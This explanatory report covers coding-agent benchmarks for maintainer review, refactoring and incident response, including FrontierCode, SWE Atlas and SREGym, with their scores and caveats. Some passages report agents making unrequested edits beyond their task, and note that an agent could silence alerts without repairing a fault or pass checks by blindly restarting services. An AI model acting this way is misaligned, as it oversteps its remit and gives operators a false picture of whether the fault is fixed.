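The same model, graded by the same method, scores 13% or 87% depending on which third of the tasks is used, so a headline such as "the best model scores 13%" mostly reflects the choice of tasks. Kimi K2.6 scored much closer to Opus 4.8 on the easiest third than on the middle third, which suggests the choice of model matters less on easier work.

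Even the easiest third of the tasks is a poor guide to the small bugs a project receives in a normal week, because Cognition wanted challenging tasks. Lu and colleagues also do not explain how they ranked the tasks by difficulty. If they ranked them by how often models had failed, the high scores on the easiest third would partly be a result of the sorting. FrontierCode's patches are smaller than those in DeepSWE, yet agents find its tasks harder, so a small patch evidently does not guarantee an easy review.

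The scores also reflect each model's best setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks as it works. Cognition runs each model five times at every available setting and reports the highest average. A team that keeps the default setting may get worse results.

### Version 1.1

Cognition revised the benchmark within a month. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 scored 46.5% on the hardest 100 tasks of version 1.1, up from 34.3% in version 1.0. The model was the same, so the 12-point gain must come from changes in the benchmark or in how Cognition ran it.

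According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version lets agents use the internet for legitimate purposes, but a run scores zero if the agent consulted a source that contains the solution. This penalty would not raise scores by itself, so something else probably changed too. Anyone who plots a June score and an October score on the same chart without noting the version will overstate how fast the models improved.

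The following scores are all for the 100 hardest tasks in version 1.1.

| Model | Score | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.9% | September 2026 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | September 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | October 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5% | September 2026 |
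| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.0% | July 2026 |

The best score on this version rose by about eight points between July and October. With only 100 tasks, the standard error on each score is probably around four points, so the ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out too late for these comparisons, and Cognition's public leaderboard now uses the harder version 2.0.

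Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it sells Devin and also trains models, which it grades on its own benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opens with SWE-2's FrontierCode score and a comparison with the price of Fable 5.1. Among the eight models for which Cognition later listed scores on both versions of the benchmark, SWE-2 came third on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0. That could be because the newer tasks are larger, or because Cognition had tuned the model to the kind of work that version 1.1 rewards.

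Outsiders can't easily check this because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Epoch AI copies its figures from Cognition's leaderboard, so its page is not an independent measurement. Cognition does rank two competitors' models above its own on both versions, which is some reassurance.

### Poor judgment or too little guidance

One explanation for these results is that agents lack an experienced developer's judgment about what makes code good. Another is that nobody told them what the maintainers wanted or gave them a chance to revise. METR leans toward the second explanation. It says it has not shown a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and it expects better prompting to solve many of the remaining problems with quality and project standards.

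METR's study put the agents at a disadvantage. They had one attempt and no feedback, while the human patches were the final versions that projects had merged, probably in most cases after a reviewer had commented on an earlier draft. METR did not measure how often maintainers would accept a human developer's first draft. A project's CI would also have reported some of the agents' faults, such as style violations, within minutes, and an agent working in that project could have corrected them before anyone reviewed the code.

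But a lack of guidance can't explain everything METR found. A style guide would not have helped with patches that failed to fix the bug, since fixing it was already the task. And maintainers liked GPT-5's code less than the Anthropic models' code, even though GPT-5 had the same tasks and harness and passed about as many tests, so that difference has to come from the model.

FrontierCode tests part of the second explanation, because its agents receive the project's guidelines on testing and style. The best agent still scored only 54.6% on the hardest 100 tasks. Cognition says models have become very good at following long, careful specifications but struggle with unstated constraints, such as reusing what the codebase already provides and writing tests that would catch a real bug. Contributors learn these constraints by reading the surrounding code, and general guidelines seldom list them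 all.

Even so, some of these failures look easy to fix. In the example task about warning messages that Lu and colleagues published, Opus 4.8 repeatedly wrote code that worked but failed a blocker over how it printed longer messages, a requirement the instructions did not mention. A human newcomer might well have made the same choice, and one sentence from a reviewer would probably have corrected it. FrontierCode doesn't give agents reviewer feedback, so, like METR's study, it doesn't measure how well they respond to review.

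For a team, the two explanations differ mainly in how much work they create. Someone can write instructions once and the agent can use them for every task, whereas review comments take a person's time on every patch. Poor judgment creates the most work, because the reviewer must find faults that the agent does not recognize, including functional ones that the tests missed. The results so far suggest that general instructions alone will not close the gap on difficult tasks. METR proposes measuring what review adds by letting both agents and people revise their work and comparing how long each takes to reach a finished patch.

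## Refactoring a piece of code without changing what it does

An agent fixing a bug can tell it has finished when something that failed before now works. Refactoring has no such signal, because the tests already pass before the agent starts and would still pass if it changed nothing.

### Extracting a function, step by step

Scale AI's *SWE Atlas*, a 2026 benchmark, includes a refactoring task from SimpleLogin, an open-source email-forwarding service. When a user deletes a custom domain, the code behind the web page marks the domain as awaiting deletion and schedules a background job to remove it. The agent has to move those steps into a separate function that the page's code calls.

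The first step is to decide what behavior must stay the same. Here, the new function must still mark the domain and schedule a job with the same name and label for the domain's ID. Another part of the program presumably looks for that name and label, so an agent that tried to improve them could leave domains undeleted.

Next, someone has to check that the tests cover this behavior. A test that only looked for a confirmation message on the page would pass even if the function never scheduled the job. If the tests have a gap like this, the engineer or agent should write a test that covers it and passes on the old code before refactoring.

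The agent then creates the function `delete_custom_domain` in another file and replaces the old code with a call to it. It also has to find every other place that uses or repeats the old code, and delete whatever the program no longer needs. In this task, that includes four unused imports, which are lines that make code from other files available.

The last step is to compare how the old and new versions behave by running the same tests on both and, ideally, giving both the same new inputs.

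Extracting a function, renaming a variable and merging two copies of the same logic are local edits. A structural refactoring moves responsibilities between modules, the larger parts of a program, for example by splitting a module that does too much. Structural changes usually affect more code, but even a rename can require many edits if hundreds of places use the name.

### How often the behavior changes

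Tests can only check the cases their writers thought of. To cover more cases, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) used differential fuzzing in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*. This method automatically generates thousands of inputs, runs the old and new code on each, and compares the results. They found that 19–35% of refactorings by six language models, including GPT-4o, changed what the code did. The existing tests missed about 21% of these faulty refactorings.

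If that 21% applies to every model, roughly 5 to 10% of the refactorings that passed the tests had changed the code's behavior. The models are old and were not agents that could run the tests and correct themselves, so current agents probably make fewer such errors. But the share of errors that go unnoticed depends partly on the tests, which a better model does not improve.

*DIFUZZI* (2026) is a public tool that automates this comparison and needs no existing tests. If it finds a difference, the behavior has changed, but if it finds none, the two versions may still differ on an input it didn't try. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise advises reviewers to treat a passing test as evidence about the tested behavior only. Fuzzing is easiest for functions that take a value and return another. SimpleLogin's function changes a database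 and schedules a job, so a fuzzer would have to compare those effects too.

Tests that check only results also don't measure speed. In *FrontierRefactor* (2026), a benchmark of 60 refactoring tasks meant to make code faster, 208 of the agents' submissions (19.3%) ran slower than the original code. Across tasks, the agents' test pass rate had almost no correlation with how often they made the code faster.

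### Unfinished refactorings

SWE Atlas has 70 refactoring tasks. To succeed at one, an agent must write a patch that passes the tests and meets every mandatory item on a checklist. Software engineers wrote the checklist, and a language model checks the patch against it. The checklist covers, for example, whether the new function exists, whether the agent removed the old code, and whether every caller uses the new version.

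| Agent (results as of June 2026) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 44.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 33.8% |

Scale AI gives each score a margin of error of about seven points either way and ranks the first five agents in this table as tied for first. Even that margin is probably too narrow, because Scale AI calculates it as if three attempts at the same task were three different tasks.

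*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the benchmark, found that every model analyzed would have scored 60–80% if it had only needed to pass the tests. The checklist lowered the scores mainly because agents left the work unfinished. They often created a new shared function without deleting the original, or updated only some of its callers.

One task comes from k6, a tool for testing how well websites cope with heavy traffic. The agent had to replace a two-step way of running a script with a single method, `RunSourceData`, and remove the old method `SetMain`. A second call to the new method for the same script was supposed to return the stored result. Opus 4.7 did all of this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left the old ones in place, and its version ran the script again on every call. A hidden test caught the repeated runs in all three attempts.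 Tests would probably not have caught the leftover methods, since unused code does not affect what the program does.

These tasks are larger than most small maintenance jobs. Their reference solutions change between 35 and 2,073 lines, and agents generally did worse on the larger ones. SWE-Refactor is a better guide to small refactorings because its Java tasks change about 52 lines in 1.1 files on average. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 Codex, a 2025 model, completed 75% of them.

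By contrast, the best result in *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) was 41.2%, by GPT-5.2, on tasks that change 11.5 files on average. The paper also examines the edits of two agents, which changed about as many files as the human developers when a task needed up to five, but too few on larger tasks. Task size may not explain the whole difference from the SWE-Refactor results, because the two benchmarks also use different programming languages and tests.

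Refactoring scores have risen quickly. On 30 of the SWE Atlas refactoring tasks, Anthropic's Opus models improved from under 20% with Opus 4.1 in August 2025 to 45% with Opus 4.7 in April 2026.

### A warning message that prints correctly

Leftover code is easy to find by searching, but a task in FrontierCode, the benchmark that grades patches against maintainers' requirements, has a subtler fault. The task comes from jsonschema, a C++ program that prints warnings from many places in its code. The agent has to write one function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for all these warnings. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the text to standard error, the output channel programs normally use to report problems.

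Most of this task is refactoring. But it also requires warnings to appear whether or not the user has asked for detailed output, so the agent first has to check whether any existing warning depends on that setting.

The difficulty is with warnings that run over several lines. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function, as in this simplified version:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
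              << "Second line\n";
```

Lu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line only. It sent the rest straight to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, and both avoid repeating the prefix on the second line. Either would pass a test that checks only the program's output. But the maintainer had made this a blocking criterion, so the agent's patch failed.

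The agent's version is correct only as long as `LOG_WARNING()` writes to standard error. If a maintainer later changed it to write to a log file, the first line of each long warning would go to the file, but the rest would still appear on the screen. With the first version, editing one function would redirect every warning in full. The refactoring was meant to let maintainers change how warnings work in one place, but with the agent's version they would also have to edit every long warning.

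Ordinary tests would miss this fault because it would appear only after a future change. A tester could expose it by temporarily redirecting `LOG_WARNING()` and checking whether any part of a warning still reached standard error, but only a tester who already suspected the problem would think to do that. A reviewer who knew why the project wanted the function could find the fault by reading the patch.

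### Rewriting code that already exists

Agents also write new code for things the project can already do. The program still works, but if the code has a bug, someone has to find and fix it in two places.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, measured how often agents miss existing functions they could reuse. They gave agents 75 series of five programming tasks, with each task building on the code from earlier ones. The tasks added new functions to five Python libraries rather than refactoring existing code, but an agent can miss an existing function in the same way when refactoring. For each task, the researchers checked whether the agent's code called the same existing functions as a reference solution.

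The study tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3, each in two harnesses. On the first task, the one most like a single small job, the agents used 52% to 81% of the library functions that the reference solution used. DeepSeek's model did best. A good solution might not need all the same functions, so some of the misses may have been harmless.

The share of task series that contained a rewritten copy of an existing function rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth. The share of tests the agents passed hardly changed.

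One cause was that agents read a smaller share of the relevant library functions as the series went on, falling from 83.6% on the first task to 35.4% on the fifth. That can't be the whole explanation, because they read nearly all of the relevant functions they had written earlier, yet the share of those they used fell from 83.9% on the second task to 69.1% on the fifth.

Giving an agent a short list of functions it wrote earlier may help it reuse them. Qwen3.7-plus reused 30% of its own relevant functions with no information about earlier tasks, 29% with the complete source code of its earlier work, and 68% with a list of the functions' names and what each one did. However, the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions and the source code did not, so Ma and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from the list itself. With the list, the agent also explored the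 codebase less and used fewer of the library functions that were not listed.

### What agents refactor in real projects

Benchmarks test refactorings that researchers choose. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead examines what agents do in practice, using 12,256 pull requests that agents made to 1,613 open-source Java projects. Codex produced 94% of the pull requests and only 27 of them came from Claude Code, so the results mainly describe how people used Codex in 2025. A program that compares code before and after each commit (a saved set of changes) found 51,412 refactorings in the pull requests' 14,998 commits.

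In the 3,907 commits whose messages suggested that refactoring was intended, the most common kinds of refactoring were local edits. Renaming a variable made up 7.6% of the refactorings and changing a variable's type 6.8%. Renames of variables, parameters, methods and class attributes together made up about 22%, while extracting a method made up 3.0%. The most common structural change was moving a class (a unit of code that groups data with the functions that use it) to another part of the program, at 5.3%, though nearly a third of those moves were in five commits.

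Human developers do a similar mix of refactoring. Edits confined to the inside of a function made up 27.6% of the agents' refactorings and 24.4% of those in an earlier study of people. The reasons for refactoring differed more. Removing duplication was the main purpose of only 1.1% of the agents' refactoring commits, compared with 13.7% for people. This comparison is rough because a language model inferred the agents' purposes from commit messages and pull request titles, whereas the human figures came from a survey of Microsoft developers.

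The measured improvements were small. Refactorings that changed both a function's interface and its contents, such as extracting a method, shortened the class by a median of about 15 lines. Some of that code had moved elsewhere, and the researchers did not measure whether the project as a whole became simpler. The median change was zero for the number of code smells, which are patterns such as overlong methods that suggest poor design. These measures don't capture the main benefit of a good rename, which is that it makes code easier to understand.

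Maintainers had merged 86.9% of the Java pull requests, but that figure covers all kinds of work. For refactoring alone, *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 322 of 438, or 73.5%. Of those 322, 40% introduced problems that Pylint, a Python code checker, could detect, and 8% introduced warnings from a security checker. Many of these may have been trivial, but a merge is still weak evidence that code is clean.

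*Evaluating Autonomous Coding Agents for Code Refactoring and Maintainability* (Joshi, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, is a larger study that followed the code after it was merged. It compared agents' and people's work in 321,986 pull requests, covering ten agents and four programming languages. Agents refactored less often than people and used fewer kinds of refactoring, but each refactoring tended to affect more code. After the merge, code that agents had modified was more likely to contain code smells, while other measures of maintainability were broadly similar.

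Joshi tracked the code from three days to two months after the merge. Its maintainability followed similar trends whether agents or people had written it, but developers returned more often to the parts agents had modified. They may have been fixing the agents' mistakes, or the agents may have been working on parts of the program that were changing quickly anyway. The full thesis is under embargo until January 2027, and its public abstract does not give the size of these differences.

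### Edits nobody asked for

Agents sometimes refactor code while doing other tasks. For example, an agent might rename nearby variables while fixing a bug. In the Java study, 36.6% of the refactorings were in commits whose messages did not announce any. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers counted a message as announcing a refactoring if it contained any of 87 patterns, including general words such as "add", "fix" and "change". Some of the unannounced refactorings may have been necessary or part of the user's request. People also mix refactoring with bug fixes, but the study has no comparable figure for them.

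Extra edits make review harder because the reviewer has to check the fix and also confirm that the tidying didn't change the code's behavior. Horikawa and colleagues recommend telling agents not to refactor beyond the task and to put any cleanup in a separate commit or pull request. A project can also enforce limits automatically. In FrontierCode, a maintainer can specify which files the agent may change, limit the number of changed lines, or have a language model check that the edits stay within one function.

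Clear instructions help too. *CodeTaste* tests agents on 100 large refactorings that human developers had done. When agents had detailed instructions, about half of the lines they changed matched the patterns the researchers were looking for, compared with 48.5% in the human patches. The agents apparently made no more unrelated changes than people did.

In a second version of the test, the request named only an area to improve, in 38 characters on average. GPT-5.2's score, which combines passing the tests with making the expected changes, fell from 69.6% to 7.9%. In some of the failures that Thillen and colleagues describe, agents fixated on details such as a typo in a class name and ignored the wider problem. Making a plan first raised GPT-5.2's score to 15.1%. The benchmark compares the agents' changes with what one developer chose to do, and other choices might have been just as good,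 so the low scores don't prove that the changes were bad. But a developer who wants a particular refactoring is more likely to get it by describing it in detail.

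## Responding to an alert: results on test systems

A developer requesting a refactoring can describe it in detail, but an alert may show only that more than 10% of requests are failing. The on-call engineer or agent then has to find out what needs doing.

### From alert to recovery

Suppose an online shop's monitoring raises that alert. The engineer first has to decide whether the problem is real, because a brief spike may pass by itself and a badly chosen threshold can trigger an alert when nothing is wrong. The engineer then groups related alerts, because a single fault can set off a dozen. Large websites usually consist of many small programs, called services, that send each other requests. If the cart service fails, the checkout service that depends on it fails too.

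The next step is diagnosis, which draws on logs (messages that programs write as they run), metrics (measurements such as memory use and error rates) and traces (records of a request's path from service to service). Recent changes are also worth checking. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a large cloud service in which faults in code and configuration (the settings that programs run with) caused 39.5% of the most serious incidents.

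To mitigate the failure, the engineer might roll back a release, restart a service, add capacity or correct a setting. They can do this before fully diagnosing the problem, and leave the code fix until the service is working again. Finally, they confirm that users' requests keep succeeding, not just that the alert has stopped.

Fixing the code is the only step in responding to an alert that resembles a SWE-bench task. In SWE-bench, the agent starts from a written bug report, and only the agent changes the code while it works. When an alert fires, nobody has described the problem yet, the symptom may appear in a different service from the fault, and the system keeps changing during the investigation. A wrong action can also make the outage worse.

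### How SREGym grades an agent

Researchers can measure these skills by breaking a test system on purpose. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 90 problems made this way. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping live systems working.) The test systems are demonstration applications, including an online shop and a train-ticket service, with simulated user traffic. They run on Kubernetes, widely used software that starts, connects and restarts services. The faults range from wrong settings and buggy code to failing disks. An agent can read the logs, metrics and traces, and can run Kubernetes commands that change the system.

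In a simple example from a shorter paper, Clark and colleagues misspell the name of a program that manages a database as `tidb-operatorr`, with an extra r. Kubernetes can't find anything with that name to download, so the program never starts.

The agent makes two submissions. The first is a diagnosis in words, which a language model compares with the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions. Three ask whether the agent named the right component, three whether it correctly described what was wrong, and three whether it got the extent of the failure right. A diagnosis needs at least seven yes answers to pass, so it fails if all three answers on any one point are no. The grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

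In its second submission, the agent declares the mitigation finished. Software then checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy, using evidence such as the share of user requests that succeed. It does not rely on alerts, because an agent can silence them without repairing anything. On an earlier benchmark, *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a script that only restarted services repeatedly could "solve" 8 of the 18 mitigation problems.

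Clark and colleagues tested three agents: Claude Code, Codex and Stratus, which is designed for this kind of work. Each agent attempted every problem three times in a quiet system and three times with distractions, such as unrelated services restarting or network delays. Across all runs, the agents diagnosed 38.1% to 72.6% of the faults and mitigated 40.4% to 78.5%. The table gives the results for the quiet system.

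| Agent and model (early 2026) | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Both in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% |

The model mattered a great deal. With Sonnet 4.6 in place of Kimi K2.5, Stratus mitigated nearly twice as many faults.

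### One missing setting

One of the problems involves the Astronomy Shop, a demonstration online store. Its frontend, the service that builds the web pages, gets the address of the cart service from `CART_ADDR`, an environment variable (a setting passed to a program when it starts). The researchers delete the variable. Every service keeps running and Kubernetes reports them all as healthy, but customers can't use their carts.

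An earlier version of the paper by Clark and colleagues shows how two agents approached this. Stratus, running Sonnet 4.6, listed the services and found no crashes. It then found that the product catalog had a memory limit of only 20 megabytes, attributed the problem to that limit and changed the catalog's settings. It never checked `CART_ADDR`, so the carts stayed broken.

Codex, running GPT-5.4, started with the traces of cart requests. These showed that calls to the cart were failing even though the services were healthy, so Codex checked the frontend's settings and found that `CART_ADDR` was missing. It restored the setting, and the shop recovered.

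The repair changed a single setting, so the patch was about as small as a patch can be. The hard part was knowing where to look. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the frontend in any of their runs on this problem. Claude Code attributed the problem to the system that collects the traces.

Clark and colleagues found that every agent they tested tended to treat the first plausible oddity as the cause and then interpret later evidence to fit. In another problem, the researchers changed a database password, and a service that needed the database kept crashing. The agents could see that the network connection to the database worked but the login did not, which points to a password problem, yet they often blamed low memory. One agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password before settling on memory.

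This habit explains why distractions hurt diagnosis. With unrelated disturbances in the background, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 72.6% to 62.6% for Claude Code and from 70.0% to 59.3% for Codex. Their mitigation rates changed by less than two points, but Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 lost 17 points on mitigation, and it often ran out of time.

### Repairing a fault without understanding it

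Mitigation held up better than diagnosis because an agent can sometimes repair a system without identifying the fault. Clark and colleagues found that after a correct diagnosis, agents succeeded at mitigation 68% to 89% of the time, depending on the agent and on whether there were distractions. After a wrong diagnosis, they still succeeded 22% to 62% of the time.

In a quiet system, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed 61.5% of faults correctly and mitigated 89.2% of those, or 54.8% of all runs. It misdiagnosed the other 38.5% but still mitigated 61.5% of those, or 23.7% of all runs. So about 30% of its successful mitigations followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 16% for Codex.

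Clark and colleagues describe two ways an agent can repair a fault it has misdiagnosed. It may recognize a symptom and apply a remedy that usually works for it, much as people restart a frozen computer. Or it may see that the failure persists after its first attempt, realize its diagnosis was wrong and try something else. Stratus, which can undo a failed repair and try again, averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Agents submit the diagnosis before they start the repair, and anything they work out later doesn't count toward it, so some of these agents may have understood the fault by the end.

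Clark and colleagues conclude from the difference in success rates that a correct diagnosis helps the agent repair the system. This is probably true, but the comparison exaggerates the effect, because harder faults make both a wrong diagnosis and a failed repair more likely, even if neither causes the other. A better test would give agents the correct diagnosis for a randomly chosen half of the faults and compare repair rates between the two halves.

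A mitigation that works by luck still meets the standard of "done" for alerts. But the team needs an explanation of the problem before it can fix the code, and a wrong explanation could lead a developer or another agent to edit the wrong program.

### Faults below the application

Most SREGym problems are similar to those in older benchmarks, but thirteen are of new kinds, and the agents did much worse on these. In the quiet system, Claude Code both diagnosed and mitigated 60.8% of the problems taken from older benchmarks but only 28.2% of the new kinds. For Codex, the figures were 57.8% and 15.4%.

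In one of the new problems, a disk returns occasional errors when a database reads from it. None of the nine runs in a quiet system scored above 0.22 out of 1 for diagnosis. The agents blamed dropped connections, too much traffic or poor error handling in the application, and none suggested checking the disk.

Others involve metastable failures, in which a system stays overloaded after the original cause has gone. For instance, the researchers set a hotel-booking application to give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times. A short slowdown then makes nearly every request time out, and the retries keep the system too busy to recover. In these problems, agents usually found the bad setting but never also identified the shortage of computing resources that had made the system vulnerable. They sometimes still restored service by correcting the setting and restarting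 the affected services.

These percentages are rough because they come from only 13 problems, with three attempts at each. Claude Code's rate on the new kinds rose from 28.2% to 48.7% when the researchers added distractions, which are unlikely to have helped, so the rise was probably due to chance. The benchmark's largest application also has only 40 services, while companies such as Uber and Netflix run thousands, so an agent there would have far more places to look.

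### SREGym-Lite and the limits of 17 faults

Newer models do much better, at least on a smaller set of 17 faults called SREGym-Lite. In *Introducing Devin Oncall* (October 15, 2026), Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues published the best score they could find for each of several models. To succeed, an agent had to diagnose and mitigate the fault in the same run.

| Model | Agent | SREGym-Lite |
|---|---|---|
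| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | CloudThinker | 76.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Devin Oncall | 85.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Devin Oncall | 94.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Devin Oncall | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Devin Oncall | 100% |

All these models became available in Devin between July and October 2026. Cognition sells Devin Oncall and ran the Devin tests itself. The other scores come from SREGym's public leaderboard, where CloudThinker, a competing agent, also reached 100% with GPT-6 Astra. CloudThinker's best score with Opus 5 was 76.5%, so newer models probably account for much of the improvement, although CloudThinker may also have changed.

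A perfect score on 17 faults is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 80%, at which the agent would fail on one alert in five. This is the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval, found by solving p^17 = 0.025 for the success rate p, which gives 0.805. If the trials are independent, an agent with a true success rate of 90% has a chance of 0.9^17, or about 17%, of repairing all 17 faults. At 80%, the chance is about 2%.

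Running the same faults again would not remove this uncertainty. The score of 45.1% can't come from one attempt at each of 17 faults, but it matches 23 successes in 51 attempts, or three attempts per fault. Repeated attempts show how reliably an agent handles those 17 faults, but learning how it handles others requires testing it on more faults.

Even so, the rise from 45% to 100% is too large to be due to chance, and the newest agents handle these faults much better than Claude Code did with Sonnet 5. These results don't show whether the agents would do as well in a real company. Rachleff and colleagues call the test systems "contained" and point out that production investigations involve old, convoluted systems and huge amounts of data. They report that agents still stop at the first plausible cause, which is why Devin Oncall has a second agent that checks the first one's reasoning.

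### ITBench-AA

In *ITBench* (2025), agents resolved only 11.4% of the site-reliability scenarios. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), which is based on it, tests diagnosis alone, and no model scores close to 100%. Each of its 59 tasks gives the agent a saved snapshot of a broken Kubernetes system. The agent can search the logs, traces and other records, but it can't try a repair. It submits a list of the components that caused the failure.

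An agent that misses any of the true causes scores zero for that attempt. Otherwise, its score is the share of the components it names that are true causes. In one task, a network rule called `frontend-block-all-ports` blocked traffic to the frontend. An agent that names only this rule scores 100%. If it also names the frontend, which was affected by the fault but didn't cause it, it scores 50%.

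When the ITBench-AA benchmark came out in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5% (Artificial Analysis, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*). GPT-6 Astra is also in these results but not in the top three, so it scored no more than 52.5%. On SREGym-Lite, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%.

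The scoring may be part of the explanation, since it heavily penalizes an agent for naming one component too many. SREGym's scoring is more lenient, and a diagnosis can fail two of the nine questions and still pass. The agents on SREGym-Lite could also test their ideas on a live system, which Clark and colleagues consider essential to the job. Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same simple harness, whereas GPT-6 Astra's perfect scores came from specialized products. The published results don't show how much each difference affects the scores.

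More investigation did not lead to better answers. In May, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM explain that models that investigate longer tend to list extra symptoms, or the tool that the researchers used to break the system. That tool did cause the failure, so an agent can lose points for tracing the problem further back than the cause given in the answer key.

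### SRE-Marathon: sixty faults in an hour

In SREGym and ITBench-AA, agents get one incident at a time and are told that there is something to investigate. Real on-call engineers have to notice problems themselves and may face several at once. SRE-Marathon tests agents under much heavier pressure than an engineer would normally face. Tian and colleagues put about 60 faults into a live application over an hour, at an increasing rate, and then continued the run for another half hour. On average, about six faults were active at once.

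Some faults come from ordinary code changes that passed the service's unit tests. In one, a new check reads only the whole-number part of a price, so the shop rejects anything that costs less than a dollar. Other faults come from wrong settings or direct disruptions, such as cutting off a service that other services depend on.

Every two minutes, the benchmark starts the agent and gives it all the alerts so far and its own saved notes. The agent has 110 seconds to investigate, report and act before the benchmark stops it. The benchmark removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, and the agent can then no longer get credit for repairing it.

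For each fault, the grading software determines whether the agent linked it to a relevant alert (a), named the exact service and faulty item (b), and repaired it in time (c). Each value is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score for a run with N faults is:

score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × (1/N) × Σ (a + ab + abc)/3

The sum covers all N faults. The value of d is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden action, such as deleting the whole application, and 0 otherwise. One forbidden action therefore halves the score, but no agent attempted any.

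For example, at minute 62, the benchmark switched an online shop's checkout service to a bad version label while four other faults were active. An agent called Keep-agent grouped the alerts correctly, named the service and the faulty label, and rolled the service back at minute 65. The service was healthy by minute 70 and stayed healthy until the benchmark removed the fault at minute 72. All three values were 1, so Keep-agent earned full credit for this fault, (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.

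If the rollback had come too late, c would have been 0 and the score for the fault would have been two thirds. If Keep-agent had repaired the service but named the wrong cause, b would have been 0 and the score would have been only one third. A repair therefore adds nothing to the score when the agent names the wrong cause. Such repairs made up 16% to 32% of successful mitigations in SREGym's quiet runs.

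Tian and colleagues tested nine agents with two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. They also tested Runbook, a set of fixed rules that uses no language model. This table shows some of the results, averaged over three applications.

| Method and model | Linked to alerts | Located | Repaired in time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook, no model | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
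| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 14.3 |

The best score was 41.3 out of 100, and nearly all of it came from grouping alerts and locating faults. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. Only Keep-agent completed all three stages for any fault. It did so for one fault with Kimi K2.5 and two with GPT-5.6 Luna.

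Runbook came second. It matches each type of alert to a fixed response, such as a rollback when the error rate is high or a restart when a service crashes. Only Keep-agent did better. It also uses fixed rules to group the alerts, and it calls a language model once in each two-minute slot. At this pace, an agent that chose every step for itself did worse than Runbook's short list of rules.

Tian and colleagues also compared the number of failed or slow user requests in each run with the number when no agent was present. Some agents seem to have made things much worse, but a large part of the differences may be due to chance. The number was 50% higher with the RAG agent running Kimi K2.5, but it was also 24% higher with OpsMem, which took only five actions in three runs with the same model, and 7% lower with ORBIT, which took none. The overall scores also vary from run to run. ReAct, for example,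 scored between 7.3 and 20.1 on the same application with three different fault schedules.

### Time limits and ability

The time limits alone would make repairs rare. With Kimi K2.5, the agents that detected many faults typically took two and a half to three minutes to report one, which leaves little time to repair a fault that lasts four minutes. On SREGym, agents took an average of 6 to 22 minutes to finish a mitigation, counting each timed-out run as 30 minutes. At that speed, even a capable agent would miss many of SRE-Marathon's deadlines.

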